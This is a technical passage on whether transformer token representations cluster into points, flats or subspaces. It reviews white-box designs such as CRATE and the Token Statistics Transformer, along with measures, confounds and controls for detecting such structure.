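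2. Each centre attends to the points with its own label and moves to their average.

Park and colleagues use negative squared distances as attention scores and set β to infinity, so all the weight goes to the closest match or is shared equally among ties. Each layer then performs one round of k-means. They write the cluster labels in binary, which adds 10 entries to each token for 1,000 clusters, compared with 1,000 in an earlier construction. They also train one-layer versions with β = 1 on many clustering problems, using a smooth approximation of the k-means objective as the loss. Each trained model works only for a fixed number of dimensions and clusters.

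Neither result shows that language models cluster their tokens in this way. The networks in both studies are given clustering problems as input and a clustering loss to minimise, and the exact k-means construction also starts with tokens reserved for the centres. A language model learns to predict text, and its prompts contain no tokens reserved for centres. Both studies also concern clusters around points rather than flats. A transformer that carried out K-flats would have to do more than average the points in each cluster, because refitting a flat also requires finding the directions in which its points vary.

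## Can a transformer be designed to sort tokens into subspaces?

K-flats has to refit its flats for every new data set. Yi Ma and colleagues avoid this by storing the subspaces in a transformer's weights. Training on many inputs determines the subspaces, and each layer should then move the tokens of a new input closer to them. The group calls these networks "white-box" transformers because it derives each layer from a stated objective. Its textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), also interprets ordinary networks, including transformers, as algorithms that compress data step by step.

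The subspaces in these designs are linear and differ in direction, unlike the parallel hyperplanes in the theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues. Evidence for one kind of clustering therefore doesn't support the other.

### Coding rate and rate reduction

The objective starts from the coding rate. For n tokens in d dimensions, with the token vectors as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ)

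The matrix ZZᵀ/n records how far the tokens extend from the origin in each direction. Its eigenvalue λᵢ is their mean squared coordinate along the i-th eigenvector. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

R(Z) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + dλᵢ/ε²)

A direction in which every token has a zero component adds log 1 = 0 to the coding rate R. With base-2 logarithms, R estimates the number of bits per token needed to record the tokens with an error of about ε, if they come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin. Even a tight cluster has a high coding rate if it lies far from the origin.

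Suppose ε = 1 and four tokens lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both eigenvalues are 2, so R = log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per token. If we group the tokens by axis and code each pair separately, the rate falls to ½ log₂ 9, or 1.58 bits per token. The rate reduction is the difference, 0.74 bits. If we instead pair (2, 0) with (0, 2) and (−2, 0) with (0, −2), each pair has the same eigenvalues as the whole set, so the rate reduction is zero.

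*Token Statistics Transformer* cites an earlier proof that, if the size of the tokens is suitably limited, maximizing the rate reduction puts each group of tokens in its own low-dimensional subspace, at right angles to the others.

### CRATE

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, built the first transformer of this kind, CRATE. They had no group labels for the tokens, so they replaced the groups with subspaces. Each attention head k has a matrix Uₖ whose columns are p perpendicular unit vectors, and the compression term adds up the coding rates of the tokens' coordinates in these subspaces:

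Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ)

The full objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀, where ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of Z.

Without groups, the two coding rates no longer distinguish sorted tokens from unsorted ones. If the four tokens move to (±1.41, ±1.41), midway between the axes, their mean squared coordinates are still 2, so neither R nor Rᶜ changes when the subspaces are the two axes. Only the sparsity term ‖Z‖₀ changes, from 4 to 8. Both rates depend on the tokens only through ZZᵀ, which is the same for many different arrangements, so only the sparsity term can favour sorted tokens.

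Yu and colleagues turn the objective into a network by making each layer one step of an optimisation algorithm. The first half of a layer should lower Rᶜ by gradient descent. Let Aₖ = UₖᵀZ hold the tokens' coordinates in subspace k, let γ = p/(nε²), and let κ be the step size. The exact step is

Z → Z − κγ Σₖ UₖAₖ(I + γAₖᵀAₖ)⁻¹

The matrix AₖᵀAₖ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens within subspace k, which is where a comparison between tokens enters. Several approximations lead from here to attention:

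1. Expand the inverse as I − γAₖᵀAₖ. This is accurate only when γAₖᵀAₖ is small. The step becomes Z − κγ Σₖ UₖAₖ + κγ² Σₖ UₖAₖAₖᵀAₖ.
2. Replace the dot products AₖᵀAₖ with their softmax, so that each token draws mainly on the tokens most similar to it. Yu and colleagues justify this by arguing that only tokens from the same group should denoise each other.
3. Leave out the term −κγ Σₖ UₖAₖ. Yu and colleagues keep it in the derivation, as a factor of 1 − κγ on each token, but not in the layer they build.

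Up to constants, the result is

zᵢ → zᵢ + Σₖ Uₖ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ Uₖᵀzⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the softmax weight from the dot product of Uₖᵀzᵢ and Uₖᵀzⱼ. This is multi-head attention with a skip connection, except that Uₖᵀ serves as the query, key and value matrix of head k, and Uₖ maps the result back to full width.

The third approximation reverses the effect of the step. Suppose γ = 1 and κ = 0.1, and the squares of the tokens' coordinates along a single direction add up to 1. The exact step multiplies these coordinates by 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. Before the softmax is applied, the remaining term multiplies them by 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the tokens spread out. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) discovered this problem in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. They sent 196 random tokens through 12 attention-only layers with six subspaces, and Rᶜ rose at every layer, with or without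 the softmax. It also rose when they restored the missing term but kept the expansion of the inverse, and only the exact gradient step reliably lowered it.

Yu and colleagues also give a second derivation, based on removing noise from a single token x. If the clean token comes from one of several Gaussian clouds, each confined to a subspace, and the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the best estimate is approximately

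Σₖ wₖ UₖUₖᵀx, with wₖ proportional to exp(|Uₖᵀx|²/2σ²)

This formula sorts tokens. For x = (3, 1), σ = 1 and the two axes as subspaces, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the estimate is (2.95, 0.02), almost on the first axis. But the softmax here compares subspaces, whereas in CRATE it compares tokens within each head. If there is only one token, its weight is 1 in every head. If the subspaces are also perpendicular and fill the space, the heads' outputs add up to (3, 1), so the token stays where it was. The competition between subspaces is what sorts the token, although Yu and colleagues call the difference minor.

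The second half of a CRATE layer replaces the feed-forward network. It writes each token as a combination of vectors from a learned dictionary and sets small coefficients to zero. Tokens with few nonzero entries lie in a union of subspaces spanned by coordinate axes. These subspaces need not match the ones in the attention heads.

### Token Statistics Transformer

*Token Statistics Transformer* (ToST) restores the groups. A membership matrix Π gives the probability Πⱼₖ that token j belongs to group k, and each row sums to one. The memberships come from the denoising formula above:

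Πⱼₖ is proportional to exp(|Uₖᵀzⱼ|²/2η)

where training sets η. The compression term is now the average coding rate of the groups, as in the example with four tokens on two axes.

The design then avoids the determinant. For a symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues and any orthogonal matrix U, log det(I + cM) is at most Σᵢ log(1 + c(UᵀMU)ᵢᵢ), with equality when the columns of U are eigenvectors of M. If M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and c = 1, for example, the determinant is 8 and the product of the diagonal entries is 9. A layer that lowers this upper bound needs to know only the group's mean squared coordinate along each column of Uₖ. One gradient step gives

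zⱼ → zⱼ − (τ/n) Σₖ Πⱼₖ UₖDₖUₖᵀzⱼ

where τ is the step size. In the implemented version, the diagonal matrix Dₖ has entries 1/(1 + m), where m is the mean square for that direction. If m is 9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the entries are 0.10 and 0.91. With a combined step size of 0.5, a token that belongs fully to the group keeps 95 per cent of its first coordinate and 55 per cent of its second. The layer therefore shrinks directions that the group hardly uses.

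Tokens influence each other only through these averages, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n, compared with n² for ordinary attention. With 10,000 tokens, ToST's attention layers ran about ten times as fast as those of a vision transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images, and used about a hundredth of the GPU memory.

But this argument works best when each Uₖ is a full basis of the space, and the actual heads are smaller. The small ToST model has 384 dimensions and eight heads of 48 dimensions each. If heads of this size are perpendicular, head k can only shrink a token within subspace k. In the two-axis example, a token at (3, 0.5), with η = 1 and a mean square of 9 along the first axis, has a 99 per cent membership in the first group. The second head therefore hardly changes the stray coordinate of 0.5, while the first head shrinks the coordinate of 3 by about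 5 per cent, so the token ends up at a slightly larger angle to its own axis. The mathematical bound for small heads assumes that each group already lies in its subspace.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR² Objective*, criticise how ToST assigns tokens to groups. ToST computes memberships from the subspaces, so a poorly learned subspace also produces wrong memberships, and a token has to join some group even if it fits none. Their version, DMST, computes memberships directly from the tokens with separate learned weights. It sets memberships below a threshold to zero, then uses the memberships to select parts of one large shared space as the subspaces. DMST scored 1.08 to 1.45 percentage points higher than ToST on ImageNet-1K, a standard test of image classification with 1,000 classes, and its peak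 memory use was 21 per cent lower. However, a high membership in DMST no longer means that a token lies near a given subspace, so we can infer little from these improvements about whether tokens are geometrically sorted.

### An attention-only transformer

Wang and colleagues keep CRATE's attention, remove the other half of the layer, and prove that the remaining layers can denoise tokens. They model the tokens as the noisy union of subspaces described earlier. For the theorem, they assume that a token's coordinates have variance 1 in its own subspace, and that its noise coordinates in the other subspaces have variance δ². They also assume that the subspaces are perpendicular, have the same dimension p and hold equal numbers of tokens, and that the layers already have the correct matrices Uₖ.

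The signal-to-noise ratio of a cluster is the size of its tokens' components in their own subspace divided by the size of everything else. The theorem uses a modified softmax that replaces every weight above a threshold τ with τ and every other weight with zero, where τ is more than ½. If p is large enough compared with log n, and δ is at most of the order of √(log n/p), then with high probability every layer multiplies the ratio by

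1 + ητ

where η is the step size. For η = 0.5 and τ = 0.6 this is 1.3 per layer, or a factor of 23 over 12 layers. Wang and colleagues call this a linear rate, in the sense used in optimisation, although the ratio itself grows exponentially with depth.

In the proof, each token attends only to itself in the head for its own subspace, because its dot product with itself is far larger than with any other token. In every other head, no weight exceeds τ, so the head adds nothing to the token. Each layer therefore multiplies a token's main component by 1.3 and leaves its noise unchanged. No information passes between tokens, so they do not average out each other's noise. This is unexpected, because the usual purpose of attention is to exchange information.

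Even with two subspaces, the constants in the proof also require about 180,000 tokens and almost 1,300 dimensions per subspace, while an attention head in the original transformer has 64 dimensions. In addition, δ must be below 1/64. With two subspaces, this makes the main component of a typical token more than 60 times as long as its noise before the first layer, so the theorem covers only tokens that are already almost perfectly sorted. These limits may come from the method of proof, since the ratio also rose from layer to layer in simulations with δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5.

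The trained models differ from the theorem by using an ordinary softmax and learning different subspaces for each layer. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) derives another attention-only network from a different optimisation algorithm and trains it without labels.

### Accuracy against ordinary transformers

The table below shows the percentage of ImageNet-1K images that each model classified correctly. In the last two rows, "tied" means each head uses a single matrix Uₖ throughout, and "free" means each head has separate query, key and value matrices, as in an ordinary transformer.

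| Design | Parameters | Accuracy | Comparison model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8 | ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3 | ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4 |
| ToST-Small | 22.6 million | 77.9 | ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 79.8 |
| ToST-Medium | 68.1 million | 80.3 | ViT-Base | 86.6 million | 81.8 |
| Attention-only, tied | 22 million | 71.7 | CRATE | 39 million | 79.5 |
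| Attention-only, free | 15 million | 69.5 | ViT | 22 million | 72.4 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because training differed between the studies. ViT-Small, for example, scores 72.4 per cent in one row and 79.8 per cent in another.

CRATE and ToST scored just under two percentage points below an ordinary transformer of the same size, which is a small loss for layers with a mathematical motivation. But CRATE gained little from extra parameters in these tests, and CRATE-Large scored slightly below ViT-Tiny, which reached 71.5 per cent with 5.7 million parameters. The tied attention-only model scored almost eight points below CRATE, though it has only slightly more than half as many parameters.

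The gap is wider for language. Across four text collections, the average cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.84 for ToST-Base (110 million parameters) and 4.26 for GPT-2 Base (124 million). ToST needed 304 million parameters to reach 4.32. ToST was trained with settings chosen for GPT-2, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Wang and colleagues tested how often their models could predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels:

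| Model | Parameters | Correct last words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, tied | 102 million | 25% |
| Attention-only, tied | 182 million | 29% |
| Attention-only, free | 122 million | 38% |
| GPT-2 Base | 124 million | 40% |

Neither attention-only model has a feed-forward network, yet the free version almost matches GPT-2, while the tied version falls well behind even with more parameters. So in this test, most of the drop in performance comes from forcing each head to use a single subspace, the part of the design derived from the theory.

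### Do trained layers follow the derivation?

Researchers can test this question in white-box designs by computing the objective at every layer. Yu and colleagues did so for CRATE-Small on 1,000 ImageNet images. In most layers, the compression term fell and the tokens became sparser. An untrained model compressed and sparsified the tokens much less effectively, which suggests that training found subspaces suited to the task.

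The drop in the compression term is weaker evidence of sorting than it appears, because the term doesn't distinguish tokens on the axes from tokens midway between them, and it also falls if all the tokens become shorter. For the four tokens in the earlier example, halving every vector lowers Rᶜ from 1.58 to 0.58 bits without changing their directions. The growing sparsity is better evidence, but the sparse-coding half of the layer produces it directly.

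Hu and colleagues measured all three terms of the objective together in small CRATE models trained on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, the objective improved over roughly the first nine of the 12 layers and then worsened. As training went on, it became worse at almost every layer, so training moved the networks away from the objective that had motivated their design. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and that training restores information useful for classification. This finding undermines the claim that CRATE learns to optimise sparse rate reduction as a whole, though it doesn't contradict the ImageNet measurements, which tracked two of the terms separately.

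The same study compared several versions of CRATE's attention. In the version that Yu and colleagues trained, a separately learned matrix replaces the Uₖ that map each head's result back to full width. The table gives each version's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attention layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As derived, with Uₖ on the output side | 76.87 |
| As derived, but subtracted from the tokens | 81.52 |
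| Fixed random output matrix | 80.73 |
| Transposed output matrix | 85.49 |
| Separately learned output matrix (CRATE) | 86.67 |

The derived layer was the least accurate, below even a version with a random output matrix. Subtracting the attention output, which corrects the sign error and lowers Rᶜ as intended, raised accuracy by almost five points. This gives some support for compression as a goal. But the two most accurate versions change the output matrix in ways the theory doesn't justify, and the best one also has 45 per cent more parameters than the others.

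Hu and colleagues did find that, among CRATE models of the same width, those with a better value of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. At both widths they tried, the objective had a higher overall correlation with this gap than any other measure they compared. But adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy only from 86.67 to 86.79 per cent. They also caution that their experiments were small and that the correlation may not extend beyond the CRATE family.

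The evidence for ToST is closer to the claim about sorting, because ToST's compression term includes the memberships. On 500 training and 500 validation images, this term mostly fell from layer to layer. Plots of the membership matrix for several images show patches from the foreground object grouped in the same subspace. But the memberships are relative, so a token far from every subspace can still have a high membership in the one that fits it best. Clear groups in the plots therefore don't establish that the tokens lie close to the subspaces.

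The learned subspaces are only approximately perpendicular. ToST does not enforce orthogonality in practice, either between the columns of each Uₖ or between heads. *Token Statistics Transformer* and Yu and colleagues both report small dot products between the columns of different heads' matrices, and Yu and colleagues also found that these shrink in deeper layers. But Wang and colleagues point out that random low-dimensional subspaces of a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 384 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.05. Small dot products therefore do not show that training separated the subspaces, although their decrease with depth may.

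ToST also depends on parts that don't come from the theory. It uses an ordinary feed-forward network instead of CRATE's sparse-coding step, and it rescales the tokens' coordinates before computing memberships. With both changes, a small ToST model reached 91.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.6 per cent without either.

### What the designs imply about ordinary transformers

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't support their broad conclusion that subspace denoising is the core mechanism behind the effectiveness of transformers and that feed-forward layers add only marginal gains. The experiments show that a network built around subspaces can learn to classify images and predict text, but not that an ordinary transformer solves these tasks in the same way. The best attention-only language model also lacked the subspace constraint.

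Good accuracy doesn't show whether an ordinary attention layer works like CRATE's, ToST's or some variant, because layers that come from closely related objectives can perform very different operations and still learn reasonably well. CRATE's attention adds a weighted average of similar tokens, while ToST's shrinks weak directions without comparing tokens. A version of CRATE that subtracts the average outperforms the derived version, which adds it.

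The layer-wise test also cannot be applied directly to an ordinary transformer. In CRATE, Uₖ defines both the attention head and the subspace in which to measure compression. An ordinary head has separate query, key and value matrices, which may define three different subspaces, and Hu and colleagues note that sparse rate reduction then has no proper definition. Testing whether an ordinary transformer's tokens lie in a union of subspaces requires estimating the subspaces from the token representations.

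## How can subspace structure be measured?

Most clustering tools group tokens that are close together, but two tokens in the same subspace can be far apart. Each of the four claims therefore needs its own measure.

| Measure | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of inner products | Point clusters, collapse to one direction | Flats in which tokens vary freely |
| Density clustering (HDBSCAN) | Parallel subspaces or local regions with wide gaps | Flats whose internal spread exceeds the gaps |
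| Singular values, effective and stable rank | One shared subspace | Groups of any kind |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Low dimension within a union or local regions | Gaps, or whether directions agree |
| Principal angles | Shared or different directions, for given groups | Whether the groups are real |
| Spread along V's eigenvectors | The parallel hyperplanes of the theorem | The other three claims |
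| Held-out fit of mixture models | Which of the four claims fits best | Gaps between regions |

### Distances and angles

The histogram shows the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, which is their inner product after scaling both to length 1. Tight point clusters produce a peak near 1, and the histogram is often summarised by the share of pairs above 0.9. Subspaces are much harder to detect this way. Suppose the tokens are spread evenly across 20 perpendicular ten-dimensional subspaces. About 95 per cent of pairs then come from different subspaces and have a similarity of zero. The rest typically have similarities of around ±0.3, and almost none exceed 0.9.

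HDBSCAN looks for dense groups separated by sparse space. It first finds each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between points a and b then becomes

max(core(a), core(b), |a − b|)

which pushes isolated points further away. The algorithm joins all the points into a tree with the shortest possible links and removes the longest links first. It keeps the groups that survive over the widest range of thresholds and labels the remaining points as noise.

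HDBSCAN can separate flats only if the gaps between them are large compared with the spread inside them. For example, two parallel hyperplanes might be 10 units apart in 4,096 dimensions, with each of the other 4,095 coordinates varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two tokens on the same hyperplane would then typically be 90.5 units apart, and two on different hyperplanes 91.0. These distances vary by about 1.0 from pair to pair, so HDBSCAN would be unlikely to find the two groups, even though they are obvious in the coordinate that separates the hyperplanes.

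### Counting dimensions

To test for one shared subspace, place the n token vectors in the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The square of σⱼ is the sum of the tokens' squared coordinates along the j-th principal direction. Tokens in an r-dimensional linear subspace have at most r nonzero singular values. Real activations rarely have exact zeros, so researchers use continuous counts:

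stable rank = Σⱼ σⱼ² / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ), with pⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, instead use pⱼ = σⱼ²/Σₖ σₖ² and report the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ without the exponential. The effective rank of Gao and colleagues is yet another quantity, (Σσⱼ²)²/Σσⱼ⁴. These choices matter a great deal. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, they give:

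| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Nonzero singular values | 100 |
| Effective rank from σⱼ | 88 |
| Effective rank from σⱼ² | 20 |
| (Σσⱼ²)²/Σσⱼ⁴ | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 |

A low stable rank is weak evidence of a low-dimensional subspace. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the queries and keys of LLaMA 70B have a stable rank of about 0.1 per cent of the maximum, and the values about 0.5 per cent. If the maximum is 8,192, then 0.1 per cent is about 8, which means that the strongest direction holds about an eighth of the total squared size. The rest could still be spread over thousands of directions.

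Averaging singular values over prompts can also hide how many dimensions the prompts span together. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) measures the effective rank of the residual stream on prompts of about 32,000 tokens, so the number of tokens doesn't limit the result in its 1,024-dimensional models. It averages the singular values over 300 prompts and three training runs before computing the effective rank, which discards the directions those values belong to. If each prompt filled a different plane, the result would be at most 2, even though the prompts together might span hundreds of dimensions.

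Local intrinsic dimension applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) takes a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counts the principal directions needed to explain 95 per cent of their variance. The paper applies this to the input embeddings of GPT-2 medium, the 1,024-dimensional vectors that enter its first layer. In a sample of tokens, the count ranged from 508 for "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, to 635 for the fragment "oit".

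A Gaussian cloud without any low-dimensional structure scored 611, well below 1,024, because with only 1,200 points in 1,024 dimensions, chance alone makes some directions look much more important than others. The 508 for "56" should therefore be compared with 611 rather than 1,024. Lee and colleagues also found that the absolute counts change with the number of neighbours and the variance threshold, so they rely on differences between tokens.

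### Comparing the directions of clusters

Once tokens are grouped, principal angles show whether the groups share directions. If the columns of A form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of B form one for another, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. Parallel subspaces have angles of zero. For affine clusters, one must first subtract each cluster's mean, or its offset from the origin counts as a direction.

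Large angles between subspaces can easily arise by chance. Even the smallest principal angle between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is typically about 85 degrees. Noise can also make clusters with parallel subspaces look different, because a dozen tokens are too few to estimate ten directions reliably. To check for this, one can split a cluster in half, estimate its subspace from each half and measure the angles between the two estimates.

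Hyperplanes have the opposite problem. Two hyperplanes at right angles in 4,096 dimensions still share a 4,094-dimensional subspace, so all but one of their principal angles are zero. Comparing the directions perpendicular to each hyperplane works better.

### A direction for every grouping

The three-hyperplane picture is especially easy to confirm by mistake. Tokens lie on a few parallel hyperplanes if their coordinates ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ along some direction w take only a few values. If the n tokens of a prompt are linearly independent in d ≥ n dimensions, a search for such a direction succeeds for every possible grouping of the tokens.

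To see why, choose any target cᵢ for each token, such as −1, 0 or 1. We need a w with Xw = c. Because the rows of X are linearly independent, the n × n matrix XXᵀ has an inverse, and one solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹c

since Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹c = c. For the tokens (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), for example, w = (1, −2, 2) puts the first and third at 1 and the second at −1. If we would rather group the second with the third, w = (1, −2, 0) does that.

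The tokens of a 512-token prompt in a 768-dimensional model can be assigned to three hyperplanes in about 10²⁴⁴ ways. If the tokens are linearly independent, every one of these assignments can be fitted exactly, whatever the model does. Statisticians call the two-group version complete data piling, in which all points of a class have the same coordinate along w. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that such directions exist once the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one. The problem shrinks only slowly as prompts get longer. For 8,192 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the best w still explains about half the variation in randomly chosen targets.

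One remedy is to fix the direction before looking at the tokens. In the theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues, V determines it. The amount of the leading eigenvector φ₁ in token xᵢ is

uᵢ = ⟨ψ, xᵢ⟩

where ψ is the eigenvector of Vᵀ for the same eigenvalue, scaled so that ⟨ψ, φ₁⟩ = 1. (Projecting onto φ₁ itself is correct only in special cases, such as a symmetric V.) One can then divide the tokens into three groups by uᵢ and compute how much of the variance remains within the groups. At the theorem's limit this share is zero, provided the tokens occupy more than one hyperplane. But normally distributed coordinates with no groups at all leave only 19 per cent within three well-chosen groups, or 36 per cent within two. The result must be well below these figures to count as evidence. Checking every head weakens the test again, because a model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer offers 384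 directions, and the best of them may look good by chance.

The other remedy is to find w on one text and test it on another. Suppose the 512 tokens are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 768 dimensions, and we choose w to place them at −1 and 1. The squared length of w is then about 512/(768 − 512 − 1), or 2.0. Projected onto w, new tokens from the same distribution therefore follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

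The new tokens should come from a different prompt, since attention has already mixed information between tokens in the same prompt. Their values can differ from those of the old tokens, because in the theorem the starting tokens determine the offsets, but they should gather at more than one value. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) shows that, as the dimension grows, independent test points can also pile up along some directions, including ones that don't separate the classes because both pile up at the same value.

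### One family of models for all four claims

The mixture of factor analyzers allows a direct comparison of the claims. In the notation of Shafran and colleagues, the probability density of an activation x is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here N is a Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance, πₖ is the share of activations in region k, the columns of Wₖ span the region's directions, and the diagonal matrix Ψ describes noise. Each of the other claims restricts this model. The table gives the number of parameters in the offsets and directions for d = 4,096 dimensions, K = 1,000 clusters and r = 10 directions.

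| Claim | Restriction | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local affine regions | none | Kd(r + 1) | 45.1 million |
| Union of linear subspaces | every μₖ is zero | Kdr | 41.0 million |
| Parallel subspaces | all Wₖ are equal | (K + r)d | 4.1 million |
| One shared subspace | both | rd | 0.04 million |

The unrestricted model can always fit its training data at least as well as the others, so a better training fit is not evidence for local regions. A fair comparison uses the average log p(x) on held-out texts. It also helps to match the models in size. With 45 million parameters, a model can have 1,000 regions with their own directions or about 11,000 regions that share the same directions. If the model with 1,000 regions still predicts new activations better, the directions probably differ between regions.

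This comparison needs activations from many texts. A 512-token prompt in 4,096 dimensions gives only 2.1 million numbers, and each of the three clustered models has more parameters than that. The starting point of the fit also matters. Shafran and colleagues start their regions at centres found by k-means, which favours compact groups, although they also tried other starting points.

### What can imitate structure

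The most common confound is a mean vector that all tokens share. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how token vectors often concentrate in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity. If every token is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 in a random direction, nearly all pairs have a similarity of about 0.9. A histogram of these similarities would look like collapse even though the individual parts are not clustered.

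Subtracting the mean, or centring, removes this effect but can introduce others. If half the vectors are at one point and half at another, centring makes the two points exactly opposite, even if they were originally 60 degrees apart. Several theorems and conjectures predict that tokens gather at two opposite points, so a test of that prediction must use uncentred vectors. Centring can also move linear subspaces away from the origin. The points (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4) lie on two lines through the origin, but after subtracting their mean, (1.5, 1.5), neither line passes through the origin. A study should therefore report results with and without centring.

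Outlier tokens can distort singular values even more. In many language models, the first token of a prompt acquires a few enormous coordinates, called massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove what this does to the spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction then holds at least

M/(M + R)

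of the total squared size, however the other tokens are arranged. With one token of length 1,000 and 999 perpendicular tokens of length 1, this share is 99.9 per cent. The effective rank computed from σⱼ² is 1.01, but removing the long token raises it to 999.

Effects of this size occur in trained models. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's length typically rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, while the entropy of the singular values dropped. When they removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to this token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations can appear as early as the first layer and last until the final few. A single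 token may therefore cause an apparent collapse in the middle layers. To avoid this, researchers can drop such tokens or scale all tokens to length 1. Scaling gives vectors closer to what RMSNorm passes to the next layer.

Pooling activations from many texts doesn't solve the problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the amplified first token becomes almost the same for every input. Activations from 100,000 texts could therefore include 100,000 nearly identical vectors, which any clustering algorithm would report as a tight cluster. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also notes that the large values occur in nearly the same coordinates for every input. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces the influence of these large coordinates. This rescaling keeps flats flat and parallel flats parallel, but it changes principal angles and effective ranks.

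Position and word frequency can also produce groups. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that some heads in late layers attend mainly to the token itself or the one before it, which can make neighbouring tokens similar regardless of meaning. Repeating one token many times in a prompt helps isolate positional effects, because the tokens then differ only in position and in what precedes them. Bernas and colleagues tracked input embeddings during training and found that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT. Tight clusters of common words may therefore partly reflect how often the model saw them.

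Finally, the settings of a clustering algorithm can produce clusters from noise. If HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is two, any close pair can count as a cluster. Two points are each other's nearest neighbours if their similarity is the highest of the 2n − 3 similarities that involve either one. For n random points in a high-dimensional space, the probability of this is about 1/(2n − 3) for any given pair. Each point has n − 1 possible partners, so its chance of being in such a pair is about (n − 1)/(2n − 3), or just over one half. In a random 512-token prompt, about 128 pairs would be candidate clusters. A finding that half the tokens are clustered is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for random data.

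### Controls

A control should keep the suspected confound and remove the structure in question. The most useful controls keep different things:

- A model with random weights keeps the architecture, including normalisation and the small subspaces into which heads write. If it produces the same clusters, training did not create them. The random weights should match the trained ones in size, since larger weights can make attention sharper.
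- Shuffling the tokens before they enter the model keeps the vocabulary, word frequencies and positions but destroys the sentences. Clusters that survive probably don't depend on the meaning of the text.
- Shuffling each coordinate separately across the finished token vectors keeps the mean and any very large coordinates but removes the relations between coordinates.
- Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance keep the overall shape of the cloud but contain no separate groups.

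The Gaussian control is easy to generate. If m is the mean of the n tokens, each artificial token is

y = m + (1/√n) Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ − m)

with a fresh set of independent standard normal numbers gᵢ. For tokens on two parallel lines, the artificial tokens have the same average spread in every direction but fill the gap between the lines. Effective and stable rank hardly change, apart from sampling noise, which is why they cannot serve as evidence for groups.

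Outliers need to be removed before generating the artificial Gaussian tokens. Otherwise, a single token of length 1,000 among 1,000 tokens would add a component of typical length 32 to every artificial token, all along the same direction. The control can also be used to detect a careless search for hyperplanes, because with fewer tokens than dimensions, the search will usually find a perfect w for the Gaussian tokens too.

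## Do the tokens of a prompt cluster in trained models?

In several trained models, many tokens of a prompt end up pointing in nearly the same direction, and some form tight groups. How strongly they do this depends on the model, how many layers it runs, and whether one first subtracts the vector that all tokens share. These measurements don't concern parallel subspaces, which nobody appears to have tested for directly.

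### The ALBERT histograms

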